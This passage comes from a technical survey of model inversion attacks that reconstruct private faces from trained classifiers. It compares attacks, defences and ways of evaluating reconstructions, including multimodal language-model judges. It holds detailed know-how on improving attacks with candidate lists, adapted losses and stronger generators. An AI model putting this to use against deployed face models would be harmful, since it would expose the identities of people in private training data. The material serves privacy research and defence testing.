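| VGG16 | 35.1% | 38.0% | 16.4% | 37.7% (doubtful) |
| ResNet152 | 33.4% | 34.7% | 15.2% | 17.2% |
| face.evoLVe | 44.7% | 60.3% | 15.6% | 30.5% |
| ViT | 28.5% | 33.5% | 11.9% | 16.0% |

The doubtful entry is probably a copying error, so it is safer to leave it out. Its accuracy (37.7%) and PSNR (26.821 decibels) are identical to the white-box result for the same classifier and mask, although the Protocol 2 scores differ slightly (92.7% and 93.1%). The other black-box attacks with this mask all have a PSNR between 25.7 and 26.3, so the mistake is more likely to be in the black-box table. If the entry were correct, knowing the label would more than double the attacker's accuracy on VGG16 but add only 2 points on ResNet152.

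With the centre mask, black-box access lowered the accuracy of the attack without the label by 10 to 26 points. Much of this loss comes from the generator, which the attacker has to train without the target model's features. The attack's gain over inpainting with the same generator fell by at most about 7 points; on VGG16, it fell from 16 points to 13.5. With the T-shaped mask, the gain roughly halved on every classifier.

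Access to gradients doesn't make up for not knowing the label. With the centre mask, $K$ was between 0.58 and 0.90 under black-box access, at least as high as under white-box access on every classifier. The gap in points was smaller under black-box access, but only because an attacker without gradients can make less use of the label. On face.evoLVe the gap shrank from 24 to 16 points, and an assessor might wrongly conclude that restricting access had helped the attacker without the label catch up.

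On face.evoLVe, a black-box attacker with the label outperformed a white-box attacker without it, by 60% to 55% with the centre mask and by 31% to 27% with the T-shaped mask. On the other classifiers, white-box access helped more than the label did, although part of that advantage came from the generator.

The black-box attack's results are less favourable under Protocol 2. With the centre mask, inpainting scored 75.9%, while SecretGen without the label scored 71.1% on face.evoLVe and 70.9% on ViT. With the T-shaped mask, SecretGen beat inpainting on ViT by 68.5% to 48.4% but lost on face.evoLVe by 35.3% to 48.4%. SecretGen therefore doesn't beat inpainting for every classifier and mask under Protocol 2, although Yuan and colleagues write that it does so "by a large margin" in the black-box setting. The comparison is rough, since Protocol 2 uses a target model to label the completions and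 the paper gives a single inpainting score for all four target models.

### Public data and the generator

An attacker can learn from public data what faces look like, but the data don't normally include any of the private people. Zhou and colleagues note that a generator helps only to the extent that its images match the private data. *MIBench* tested this by attacking the same CelebA classifier with two public datasets, FFHQ (photographs) and MetFaces (1,336 faces from artworks in the Metropolitan Museum). The attacker had the label in every attack.

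| Attack | Accuracy with photographs | Accuracy with artworks | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | 5.0% | 0.8% | 4.2 points |
| KED-MI | 17.4% | 0.2% | 17.2 points |
| PLG-MI | 95.3% | 12.6% | 82.7 points |
| PPA | 93.6% | 46.3% | 47.3 points |
| IF-GMI | 98.6% | 93.4% | 5.2 points |

PLG-MI was nearly as accurate as IF-GMI with photographs but lost most of its accuracy with artworks. It needs public pictures that resemble each private person, and 1,336 artworks provide few candidates for 1,000 people. PPA depends less on close matches because it searches the full range of a large ready-made generator. *Be Careful What You Smooth For* describes PPA as more robust to differences between public and private data, but it still lost half its accuracy when artworks replaced photographs.

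IF-GMI held up much better than PPA even though both use StyleGAN2. It adjusts the generator's intermediate layers, so it can produce faces that the generator would rarely make from a random latent vector. Its reconstructions were also closer to the private photographs than PPA's when measured with a separate face-recognition network, so its high accuracy isn't just an effect of the evaluation model. A flexible search can therefore partly make up for unsuitable public data.

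A strong generator matters outside face recognition too. When *MIBench* attacked a dog-breed classifier using a different set of dog pictures, PLG-MI reached 22%, PPA 91% and IF-GMI 95%.

These experiments don't show whether better public data also help the attacker guess the label, but such data could help indirectly. SecretGen's predictor relies on chance resemblances cancelling out over many completed faces. If the generator has learned mostly from paintings, its faces may all resemble the same few private people, and the target model's confidence in those people could hide the signal from the wall.

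Yuan and colleagues always took public data from the same collection as the private data, which favours the attacker. An assessor should repeat the attack with faces from another source, keeping the target model and masked photographs the same. If inpainting and both attacks get worse but the predictor stays equally accurate, the public data affect only the reconstructed image.

### A list of possible people

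Outside knowledge can narrow the choice of label directly. The attacker may know that a photograph was taken at a particular company and that 20 of its employees are in the private data. They can keep SecretGen's scores $M(c)$ and choose only among the set $S$ of those 20 people:

$$\hat c = \arg\max_{c \in S} M(c)$$

As a made-up example, suppose the photograph shows person 417, who has only the fourth-highest score among all 1,000 people.

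| Class | Score $M(c)$ | On the list of 20? |
|---|---|---|
| 88 | 0.050 | No |
| 305 | 0.041 | No |
| 612 | 0.034 | No |
| 417 (true label) | 0.030 | Yes |
| The other 19 people on the list, added together | 0.010 | Yes |

For the same target model and photograph, the list leads the attacker to choose 417 instead of 88, which would have produced the wrong face. If the scores are reliable as probabilities, the list can also raise the attacker's confidence in 417 from 3% to $0.030 / (0.030 + 0.010) = 75\%$.

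How much a list helps depends on how close the predictor was to the right answer. Suppose the list contains the right person and 19 others picked at random from the remaining 999. The attacker guesses correctly if none of the people who score above the right person are on the list. If $r$ is the right person's rank among all 1,000, the probability of this is

$$\prod_{i=0}^{r-2} \frac{980 - i}{999 - i}$$

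for $r$ of 2 or more. Each factor is the chance that the next higher-scoring person is missing from the list, given that the previous ones were.

| Rank of the true label among 1,000 | Chance of a correct guess with a random list of 20 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 11 | 82% |
| 51 | 37% |
| 101 | 13% |

If a predictor ranks the right person 11th, its top guess is wrong, but an attacker with a short list of candidates can usually still identify the person because the list rules out the ten people ranked higher. Two models with equally accurate top guesses may therefore leak very different amounts to such an attacker, so an assessor should record the rank of the true label for each photograph as well as whether the top guess was right.

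Real lists are rarely random, however. Colleagues may have been photographed in front of the same office wall, and relatives may look alike. The people on the list are then the hardest for the predictor to tell apart. A realistic test should use groups like these.

A list can also be wrong. If the predictor is right for 50% of photographs without a list and for 80% with a correct list, using a list improves accuracy only if it contains the right person more than $0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5\%$ of the time. The attacker can instead keep everyone as a candidate and multiply each person's score by the probability, estimated before running the model, that the person is in the photograph. If there is a 90% chance that the person is one of the 20 on the list, each of them gets a weight of 4.5% and each of the other 980 gets about 0.01%. Someone off the list can still win, but only with a score more than about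 440 times the highest score on the list.

Shortening the list from 1,000 names to the one correct name takes the attacker from having no outside knowledge of the label to knowing it. Running the predictor with lists of 1,000, 100, 20, 5 and one name would show how much an attacker has to find out before the label-informed score becomes a fair estimate of the risk.

### What can replace the label

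Information can replace the label only if it helps to distinguish between the private people. A correct list of candidates does this most directly, and can work even when the target model has learned only a weak link between a person and the visible part. Links the model has memorised and visible features such as the mouth can also replace part of the label. An output the model computed from the hidden photograph may contain similar clues.

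White-box access and better public data mainly improve the reconstructed image. They raise the score of an attacker who knows the label, and they help an attacker who doesn't know it get more from a correct guess. Neither lets an attacker identify the person if the visible part of the image gives no clue and the model has learned no link between that part and the person.

| Information | How to vary it | Main effect on the published evidence |
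|---|---|---|
| Visible part | Enlarge the mask in steps | Changes the picture on all four classifiers, and the label guess strongly on face.evoLVe |
| Memorised links | Attack versions saved at different stages of training | Improves the label guess |
| White-box access | Add gradients while keeping the same generator | Improves the picture |
| Public data | Replace the collection or the generator | Improves the picture, with the effect on the label guess untested |
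| Candidate list | Shorten the list from 1,000 names to one | Improves the label guess by narrowing the choice (shown by calculation, not experiment) |

An assessor with little time should vary the mask and the candidate list first. Both depend on the photograph and on what people know about it, so the developer can't control them after releasing the model. The developer does control the number of training passes, and can compare saved versions quickly before release because the predictor takes under a minute per photograph.

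## Checking that a reconstruction shows the right person

Most accuracy figures for these attacks come from an evaluation model, a second classifier that predicts whose face each reconstruction shows. If this classifier matches pictures to a person they don't look like, the attacked model can appear to leak faces that nobody could recognise. In an extreme example, Wen and colleagues used the pixel-by-pixel attack from 2015 to make images that look like random noise, and an evaluation model still assigned them to the intended classes with a confidence above 0.9.

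### Faces that only a classifier recognises

Newer attacks produce realistic faces, but these can still show the wrong person. In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) call a reconstruction a false positive if the classifier accepts it as the target person but it doesn't look like them. They ran the PPA and PLG-MI attacks, picked out the reconstructions that did not show the target, and gave these to evaluation models. For comparison, they paired each of a set of ordinary photographs of strangers with a random person from the private data.

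| Attack and private data | Evaluation model | Failed reconstructions accepted as the target | Strangers accepted as the paired person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, FaceScrub | Inception-v3 | 89.04% | 0.94% |
| PPA, FaceScrub | MaxViT | 73.95% | 0.22% |
| PLG-MI, CelebA | FaceNet | 97.55% | 0.00% |

Ho and colleagues explain this through adversarial examples, which are inputs that a classifier labels differently from how people would. The familiar kind changes the classifier's label through alterations too small for people to notice. This problem involves Type I examples, where the picture changes so much that people see somebody else but the classifier's label stays the same. An inversion attack can easily produce such pictures because it searches for anything that raises the target model's confidence in person 417, whether or not people would recognise that person in the result.

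The evaluation model often makes the same mistake as the target model because both learned the same task from the same photographs. Adversarial examples made for one classifier can also fool others trained in a similar way, an effect called transfer.

The comparison with strangers probably exaggerates the effect. A failed reconstruction of person 417 may still have the right hair, age and face shape, while a random stranger usually has none of these, so some of the difference could come from partial resemblance. A stricter control would use photographs of strangers whom the target model mistakes for person 417. Whatever the cause, a reconstruction that passes the evaluation model is only weak evidence that it looks like person 417.

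### What changes with a different judge

Ho and colleagues replace the evaluation model with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a multimodal language model from Google that takes both images and text as input. For each reconstruction, Gemini receives four real photographs of the target and answers whether the reconstruction shows the same person. They prompt it to allow for differences in age, lighting, hairstyle and glasses. Judging about 72,000 images cost around $21.

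The re-examination covered 27 set-ups, four of which had defended target models. The table shows some of the other 23. Among the reconstructions that the judge rejected, the false-positive rate is the share that the evaluation model accepted.

| Attack | Private data and classifier | Public data | Accuracy by evaluation model | Accuracy by judge | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | FaceScrub, ResNet-18 | FFHQ | 91.4% | 28.4% | 90.1% |
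| IF-GMI | FaceScrub, ResNet-18 | FFHQ | 95.9% | 34.5% | 94.6% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub, ResNet-18 | MetFaces | 72.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA, VGG16 | CelebA | 98.7% | 73.7% | 99.5% |
| KED-MI | CelebA, VGG16 | CelebA | 73.1% | 69.5% | 69.8% |
| PPA | Stanford Dogs, ResNeSt-101 | AFHQ | 82.0% | 74.6% | 61.1% |

Across the 23 undefended set-ups, the false-positive rate ranged from 41% to 99%, and accuracy according to the judge never reached 80%.

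For PPA on ResNet-18, the evaluation model had a false-positive rate of 90.1%, meaning that it accepted 90.1% of the reconstructions that the judge rejected. It accepted 94.6% of those that the judge also accepted, so it hardly separates the two groups. The judge accepted 29% of the reconstructions that passed the evaluation model, compared with 28% of all reconstructions. The share of reported successes that are false is therefore about 71%, which is lower than the false-positive rate.

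The new judge also changes comparisons between attacks. PLG-MI's lead over KED-MI on VGG16 shrinks from 26 points to 4. The strong results *MIBench* reported for IF-GMI on a CelebA classifier, with artworks as public data, also look doubtful. On FaceScrub, the judge accepted almost none of IF-GMI's reconstructions from artworks, though a painted look may be part of the reason.

Switching from the evaluation model to the judge can also reverse comparisons between target models. Under PPA, a MaxViT classifier was about 12 points less vulnerable than ResNet-18 according to the evaluation model, but about 2 points more vulnerable according to the judge. An assessor choosing the safer of two models could therefore pick the wrong one.

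### How far to trust the judge

On real FaceScrub photographs, Gemini accepted 93.8% of the pairs that showed the same person and 4.4% of the pairs that showed different people. It was less reliable on reconstructions. Ho and colleagues had four people label each of 300 reconstructions and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95.2% of the images that people accepted, but also 22.9% of those that people rejected. Dropping the 85 images that people disagreed about probably made the test easier.

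An assessor can correct for such errors. Let $A$ be the share of reconstructions that the judge accepts, $s$ the share of true likenesses it accepts, and $f$ the share of other images it accepts. The share that really shows the target is then

$$p = \frac{A - f}{s - f}$$

For PPA on ResNet-18, this gives $(0.284 - 0.229)/(0.952 - 0.229)$, or about 8% instead of 28%. In a second comparison, Ho and colleagues measured the judge's false-positive rate against human judgement at 15.1%, which would give 17%. The usual evaluation model's rate in that comparison was 43.7%, so the judge was clearly better.

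For IF-GMI with artworks, the judge accepted only 1.6% of the images, so the correction gives a negative number. The judge's error rate must therefore differ between attacks, and the assessor needs a human-labelled sample for each attack.

Gemini's answers were fairly stable. For PPA on ResNet-18, changing the reference photographs moved the accuracy by about 0.4 points, rewording the question moved it by about 3 points, and switching to Gemini 2.5 raised it from 28.4% to 29.1%. But two versions of Gemini may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

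Other studies suggest caution about using such models to compare faces. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, asked open models whether two photographs showed the same person. The best model averaged 81.1% accuracy over six benchmarks, compared with 97.3% for a specialised face recogniser and 50% for guessing. They did not test commercial models such as Gemini.

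The number of reference photographs may also matter. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that the best model's error rate was 5% on a collection averaging 20 images per comparison set and 29% on one averaging fewer than four, and attributes the difference to the number of images. Accuracy also varies between groups of people. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) reports that a Gemini model compared faces correctly 80.1% of the time for Asian women and 94.5% for Black women and White men. If such a model is used to check reconstructions, estimates of how much an attack leaks could be less accurate for some groups than for others.

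Some models refuse to compare faces. ChatGPT-5 declined about 80% of same-person queries, but only 2% after Ho and colleagues removed the wording about identity. A model may also refuse by answering "no". GPT-5.6 gave that answer for 112 of 119 real faces when asked to confirm the person's name, which *Mandela-Bench* (2026) treats as refusal rather than failed recognition. Counting such answers as failed reconstructions would make classifiers look safer than they are.

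*Mandela-Bench* also found that models can rely on their memory of famous pictures instead of the image they are given. Gemini 3.8 Flash distinguished the original face from its replacement in 81 of 119 pairs when shown only the faces, but it called the complete forged picture authentic 29.6% of the time. A judge could make the same mistake with masked records, because every completion keeps the original hair and background, and CelebA and FaceScrub consist of photographs of celebrities. The assessor should show the judge only the reconstructed part of the face and compare it with other photographs of the person rather than the original.

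### Face recognisers as a second check

A specialised face recogniser can also check a reconstruction. It turns each face into a list of numbers and accepts two faces as the same person if the similarity between their lists exceeds a threshold. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) uses two recognisers, neither of which is the model under attack, and averages their acceptance rates. Such a recogniser doesn't have to learn the 1,000 private classes, which is the shared task that Ho and colleagues say causes transfer. It could still share some weaknesses with the target model, especially if both were pretrained on the same faces.

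Whether a reconstruction counts as showing the right person depends heavily on the match threshold. *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini to fill in masked faces of US senators, then compared the results with real photographs. When the threshold let 1 in 100 pairs of different people match, 8.1% of the filled-in faces failed to match the right senator. When it let 1 in 1,000,000 such pairs match, 52.3% failed. The 1-in-100 threshold is too loose for picking one person out of 1,000, because a wrong face could match about ten of them by chance.

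No single check is enough, and the usual evaluation model can be too strict. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, the same reconstructions scored 43% with one evaluation model and 90% with another.

### How many private photographs the attack reaches

An attack can produce a good likeness of every person and still miss most of the photographs. To measure this, Li and colleagues match each reconstruction to the private photograph closest to it. If $d_i$ is the smallest distance recorded for photograph $i$, their Diversity and Distance Composite Score is

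$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i\ \text{matched}} \frac{1}{d_i + c}$$

where $N$ is the number of private photographs and $c$ is a constant that keeps very small distances from dominating. A second version uses the average distance for each photograph instead of the smallest.

Suppose the private data contain five photographs of person 417, and the attacker makes three reconstructions. Two are closest to photograph A, at distances of 0.2 and 0.6, and one is closest to photograph C, at 0.5. With $c = 1$, the score is

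$$\frac{1}{5}\left(\frac{1}{1.2} + \frac{1}{1.5}\right) = 0.30$$

Attack accuracy could be 100% because all three reconstructions may look like 417, but the attack has reached only two of the five photographs. Another copy of A at distance 0.2 would not change the score, but a reconstruction closest to B would raise it.

Li and colleagues attacked a VGG16 classifier trained on 50,981 photographs of 1,000 people. PPA, the strongest existing attack they tested, reached an accuracy of 97.67% but scored only 0.32 for coverage, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most private photographs had no match, and the unmatched photographs usually had more complex features. Li and colleagues' own attack, which adds a second generator for variety, raised coverage to 0.39 at the same accuracy.

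An unmatched photograph may still be exposed, because a reconstruction can be close to it but slightly closer to another one. A match may also be poor, because each reconstruction is assigned to its nearest photograph, however distant. Wen and colleagues' results show that coverage can be misleading when distance is ignored. On a classifier trained on 20,000 photographs, the noise-like images from the 2015 attack covered 55% of them by one similarity measure, while PLG-MI's realistic faces covered 19%.

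For masked records, the equivalent check is how often a completion resembles its own original more than it resembles any other photograph of the same person. With 25 photographs per person, this would happen 4% of the time by chance.

### Why pixel similarity misses the face

For pixel values between 0 and 1, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is

$$\text{PSNR} = -10 \log_{10}(\text{mean squared error})$$

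so one extra decibel means about 21% less squared error. The results of Yuan and colleagues for face.evoLVe with the T-shaped mask show how little this reveals about identity:

| Attack | Attack accuracy | PSNR (decibels) |
|---|---|---|
| Inpainting | 12.2% | 26.356 |
| SecretGen without the label | 27.4% | 26.562 |
| GMI with the label | 46.7% | 26.563 |
| SecretGen with the label | 69.5% | 26.827 |

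The two middle attacks differ by 19 points in accuracy but by only 0.001 decibels in PSNR. Across the table, accuracy rises almost sixfold while PSNR rises by less than half a decibel. The two measures can even rank attacks in opposite orders. On ViT with the centre mask, GMI was 10 points more accurate than inpainting, but its PSNR was 1.8 decibels lower.

Small details that identify a person barely affect the average squared error over an image. If the eyes take up 2% of the image and have the same squared error per pixel as the rest, halving that squared error in the eyes raises PSNR by only 0.04 decibels.

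*Privacy-Preserving Autoencoder for Collaborative Object Detection* (2024) uses two versions of a street photograph to show that an image with a higher PSNR can reveal less private detail. In one version, noise covers everything except the face and licence plate, and the PSNR is 28.0 decibels. In the other, noise hides the private details, and the PSNR is 41.4 decibels.

PSNR also favours blurry averages, because an average minimises the expected squared error. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), an inversion attack rebuilt training images with a PSNR of 12.4 decibels. Submitting the average image of each class, which requires only the label, scored 12.6.

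In *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images* (2023), Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues asked people whether they could recognise reconstructions made from training gradients. The researchers then ranked 14 classifiers by how much each leaked, according to people and to automatic measures. The correlation with the human ranking was 0.29 for structural similarity (SSIM), a common image measure, and 0.56 for the Fréchet inception distance, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

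Sun and colleagues propose a measure called SemSim, a small network trained on people's answers. It matched human judgement more closely than existing image measures did. They also tried two evaluation classifiers, and the more accurate one scored 0.70 while the other scored 0.50. The higher score doesn't contradict Ho and colleagues, because the attacks here match gradients instead of searching for high confidence in a class, so they are less likely to produce images that fool classifiers.

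### What changes when the label is unknown

If SecretGen labels person 417 as 88, the attacker might look up photographs of 88 and find that the completed face matches them. The match would show only that the search worked, since the search was steering the face towards 88. To discover the mistake, the attacker would need to know who was in the photograph that SecretGen completed.

Even when the pseudo-label is right, high confidence doesn't prove that the reconstruction shows the right person. *Confidently Wrong* found that the attack reached almost full confidence on some defended classifiers while the reconstructed face was still far from the target.

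False positives can also exaggerate how much knowing the label helps. Suppose inpainting produces the right face 20% of the time. The evaluation model accepts 60% of completions made with the right label, but a third of those it accepts are false positives. If an attacker who doesn't know the labels guesses half of them correctly, and wrong labels do as well as inpainting, the measured scores are 60% with known labels and 40% with guessed ones. Removing the false positives lowers these scores to 40% and 30%. The gap halves from 20 points to 10, but $K$, the share of the label's benefit that the attacker keeps when guessing, stays at 0.5.

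The 27 set-ups that Ho and colleagues re-examined are all class-level attacks, so they don't show how many of SecretGen's successes are false positives. Both of its protocols use classifiers to score the results, and neither reports separate scores for right and wrong pseudo-labels. Reporting them separately is a proposal here, not an established practice. With made-up numbers for 1,000 photographs, the report could look like this:

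| Pseudo-label | Photographs | Shows the true person | Shows the wrongly guessed person | Shows neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 500 | 300 | – | 200 |
| Wrong | 500 | 50 | 250 | 200 |

Accuracy is 35% overall, but 60% when the pseudo-label is correct and 10% when it is wrong. The attacker sees 550 completions that match the person they guessed, but only 300 of these (55%) show the right person.

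### A short checklist

1. Test every evaluation model, judge and face recogniser on real photographs of the private people and of strangers, and report both kinds of error.
2. Score the inpainting baseline and both versions of the attack with the usual evaluation model and with at least one check that has not learned the private classes.
3. Ask several people to label a sample from each attack, keep the cases on which they disagree, and compare error rates across demographic groups.
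4. For masked records, judge only the reconstructed region, and keep the original photograph out of the reference set.
5. Report coverage together with distance for class-level attacks. For masked records, report how often a completion matches its own original best.
6. Don't use PSNR as evidence of identity. If you report it, include the score of an average face.
7. Report accuracy separately for right and wrong pseudo-labels, and count the completions that show the wrongly guessed person.

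## Testing defences against both kinds of attacker

A defence can stop an attacker who knows the label and do much less against one who doesn't. Both attackers use a search that follows the target model's confidence in one class, but an attacker who starts with a masked photograph must first guess the class from the hair, shoulders and background. This attacker may still be able to guess the class when a defence disrupts the search, while a defence that disrupts only the guess doesn't protect people whose names the attacker already has.

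Researchers have tested most defences only against attackers who know the label. The main exception for masked records is Yuan and colleagues' test of SecretGen against a defence called purification.

### Purifying the confidences

Purification puts a second network, the purifier, between the classifier and the user. Yang, Shao and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Model Inversion and Membership Inference Attacks via Prediction Purification*, built it as an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. The purifier receives the classifier's confidences and returns a similar list that varies less from one photograph to the next. To protect against inversion, they train the purifier to defeat an inversion network that tries to rebuild pictures from the purified confidences.

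Purification raised the inversion network's error by a factor of up to 4 and lowered the classifier's accuracy by less than 0.4%. An inversion network doesn't need the true label, so purification works against one kind of attacker that doesn't know it. *Purifier* (2022), a later design, also resisted the inversion network, and it cut the accuracy of an attribute inference attack from 31% to 21%, close to the accuracy of random guessing.

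It barely affected SecretGen. The table shows black-box attacks on VGG16 without the label. Protocol 1 scores each completion, and Protocol 2 scores a classifier trained on the completions.

| Protocol and mask | Inpainting | SecretGen, no defence | SecretGen, purified confidences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol 1, centre | 21.6% | 35.1% | 32.8% |
| Protocol 1, T-shaped | 8.1% | 16.4% | 15.1% |
| Protocol 2, centre | 75.9% | 91.5% | 91.3% |
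| Protocol 2, T-shaped | 48.4% | 83.7% | 74.7% |

Under Protocol 1, purification removed only about a sixth of SecretGen's gain over inpainting, probably because the two attacks use different parts of the output. The inversion network relies on small differences in output between photographs of the same person, which the purifier smooths away. SecretGen relies mainly on which person each completion resembles, and the purifier has to preserve that information for the classifier to work.

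The nine-point drop under Protocol 2 may mean that purification caused some wrong label guesses, which do more harm under that protocol. The cause is unclear because Yuan and colleagues didn't report how accurate the guesses were with the purifier in place, or repeat that attack with the true label.

They also left out white-box access, because an attacker who has the model can remove the purifier or any other defence that only changes the output. Zhou and colleagues describe such a defence, which alters the confidences to maximise an inversion network's error while keeping the predicted class the same. Even a black-box attacker could get around it by counting predicted classes over many completions.

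### Smoothing the predicted class

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Privacy*, propose a service that makes many copies of each submitted picture, adds random noise to each copy, classifies them all and returns only the most common class. Small changes to the picture then rarely change the answer. If the noise has strength $\sigma$, the top class wins with probability at least $p_A$ and every other class has probability at most $p_B$, the answer stays the same for every picture within distance

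$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.1$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, $R$ is about 0.13. Spread evenly over the 12,288 values of a 64-by-64 colour picture, that is a change of roughly 0.001 per value.

Jin and colleagues tested this defence against BREP-MI, the label-only attack that searches by checking where small changes flip the predicted class. They compared it with differentially private training, which limits the influence of each training record and adds noise to the updates, and randomised response, which sometimes returns a wrong class on purpose.

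| Defence | Classifier accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73% |
| Robust Privacy, $\sigma = 0.03$ | 100% | 44% |
| Robust Privacy, $\sigma = 0.05$ | 98.4% | 21% |
| Robust Privacy, $\sigma = 0.06$ | 95.0% | 17% |
| Differentially private training, least noise | 97.3% | 44% |
| Differentially private training, more noise | 61.7% | 17% |
| Randomised response, right class kept 95% of the time | 95.4% | 71% |

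At $\sigma = 0.1$ the attack succeeded only 4% of the time, but accuracy had already fallen to 81.6% at $\sigma = 0.08$. Each answer in these tests took 100 runs of the classifier. The undefended classifier had a perfect score, which suggests the test set was easy, so the loss of accuracy could be larger in practice.

The comparison also puts differential privacy at a disadvantage. Its formal guarantee weakens as a parameter called epsilon grows. Epsilon here was in the millions, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is meaningless at that level.

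### Changing how the classifier learns

Defences built into training stay in the model when somebody steals or downloads it. The main ones work as follows:

- **BiDO** adds two penalties during training. One makes the model's internal features depend less on the input picture, and the other keeps them informative about the label.
- **MIDRE**, from *Random Erasing vs. Model Inversion* (2024), blanks out a random part of each training picture, so the model sees incomplete faces.
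- **Negative label smoothing** trains the model to be overconfident. It reverses ordinary label smoothing, which gives every class a little of the label. With 1,000 classes and a strength of −0.05, the target for the true class is about 1.05 and the target for every other class is −0.00005.
- **Transfer learning** starts with a publicly pretrained network, freezes its early layers and trains only the later ones on private data, which leaves fewer parameters to store that data.
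- **Mixup** blends pairs of pictures and splits the label between their classes in the same proportions.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Mixup gave the best protection for the least loss of accuracy. These are the results for ResNet-152 under PPA, with the attacker given the label:

| Defence | Attack accuracy, FaceScrub | Test accuracy lost, FaceScrub | Attack accuracy, CelebA | Test accuracy lost, CelebA |
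|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9% | – | 73.3% | – |
| BiDO | 49.4% | 3.9 points | 19.2% | 10.0 points |
| MIDRE | 23.3% | 5.8 points | 34.8% | 15.0 points |
| Negative label smoothing | 16.0% | 4.2 points | 37.3% | 4.9 points |
| Transfer learning | 25.9% | 4.7 points | 24.5% | 16.3 points |
| Mixup | 10.9% | 1.8 points | 19.0% | 4.1 points |

### Storing the model with fewer bits

Developers save memory by quantizing a trained model, which means rounding its weights and internal values to a small set of numbers (16 for four-bit quantization). This doesn't require retraining the weights. Liu and Zhu's version adjusts the rounding to recover accuracy without pushing the classes further apart, since clearer separation could help an attacker.

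On a palm-print classifier, the four-bit version cut the success rate of RL-MIA, a black-box attack that uses confidence scores, from 54% to 26%. The classifier's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 96.6%. The test covered only 50 people, so the attack recovered 13 of them instead of 27. On an iris classifier, the same approach hardly helped, and RL-MIA's success rate fell from 90.7% to 86.7%.

Using fewer bits doesn't reliably reduce leakage. With ordinary rounding, RL-MIA succeeded on 28% of the palms at six bits and 32% at four, a difference of two people, while accuracy dropped from 98% to 60%.

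Liu and Zhu also tested an attack that rebuilds individual faces from the model's internal features and needs no label. Quantization raised the squared error by about a third for features from an earlier layer and by between 1% and 14% for a later layer. Reconstructions from the earlier layer still scored about 0.94 for structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, so someone who intercepted those features would get a close copy of the picture.

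### Protection through false confidence

*Confidently Wrong* (November 2026) examines why some of the training defences work. When shown strangers, the undefended FaceScrub classifier had an average top confidence of 0.42, compared with 0.60 for BiDO, 0.88 for MIDRE and 0.90 for negative label smoothing. The researchers then trained eight versions of each defence at different settings. Within each defence, the versions that were more confident about strangers leaked less, with correlations between −0.91 and −0.96.

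A label-informed attack starts from faces of people who don't exist. An undefended model assigns these faces low confidence for person 417, and the confidence rises as a face becomes more like 417's. A falsely confident model may already assign 0.99 to a starting face. The attack then has almost no room to raise the confidence, its gradient shrinks, and it stops at the wrong face.

To test this explanation, *Confidently Wrong* used temperature scaling to change the models' confidence without retraining them. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by a number $T$ before the softmax, which never changes the predicted class. In a two-class model, if one raw score leads the other by 8, the confidence is 0.9997. With $T = 4$, the lead shrinks to 2 and the confidence falls to 0.88.

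| Model attacked | Average confidence on strangers | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Defended, $T$ raised from 4 to 35 | 0.90 → 0.37 | 29% → 84% |
| Undefended, $T$ lowered below 1 | 0.38 → 0.94 | 90% → 56% |

The paper's introduction gives the first starting value as 24% instead of 29%, which doesn't change the conclusion. Softening the defended model's scores brought back most of the leak, and sharpening the undefended model's scores hid part of it. An attacker with white-box access can also divide the scores by $T$, and so can use the same method to get around the defence.

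However, false confidence is only part of the explanation. BiDO+, a variant trained with extra pictures of strangers, lowered confidence from 0.60 to 0.22, but attack accuracy rose only from 49% to 52%. Transfer learning also resisted the attack, even though its confidence was only 0.48.

False confidence also makes a face recogniser worse at rejecting strangers. If the developer set the threshold so that the system accepted 95% of the people it was trained to recognise, the undefended model would also accept 19% of strangers, while the model trained with negative label smoothing would accept 98%.

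Mixup avoids this problem. Its confidence on strangers was 0.27, below the undefended model's, and it had the lowest attack accuracy in seven of eight combinations of dataset, classifier and attack. The protection seems to come from blending the pictures, because ordinary label smoothing, which softens the labels but leaves the pictures unchanged, gave no protection (86.3% against 85.9%).

### Adapting the attack to the defence

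All the scores for training defences so far come from attacks with their standard settings. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, from October 2026, made two simple changes to PPA. It raised the learning rate (the size of each step in the search) tenfold and replaced PPA's loss with cross-entropy, either ordinary or negatively smoothed.

The smoothed loss applies the defender's technique to the attack. Ordinary cross-entropy, which GMI uses as its identity loss, has a gradient close to zero when the model is highly confident. With a smoothing strength of −0.05, the gradient at a confidence of 0.99 is about −0.06 instead of −0.01, so the search keeps moving even when the model is almost certain.

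The study also scored the same reconstructions with two evaluation models, one standard and one robust. The robust model was trained on images altered to fool it, so it relies more on features that people can see. The standard model recognised 96.9% of real FaceScrub photographs, and the robust one 93.3%. The table covers ResNet-152 on FaceScrub, and "adapted" means the best result from the standard attack and the two modified ones.

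| Defence | Standard attack, standard evaluation | Adapted attack, standard evaluation | Standard attack, robust evaluation | Adapted attack, robust evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 96.9% | 46.3% | 76.4% |
| BiDO | 75.4% | 87.6% | 49.4% | 65.7% |
| MIDRE | 45.6% | 70.4% | 34.3% | 55.2% |
| Negative label smoothing | 10.5% | 69.2% | 6.9% | 47.6% |
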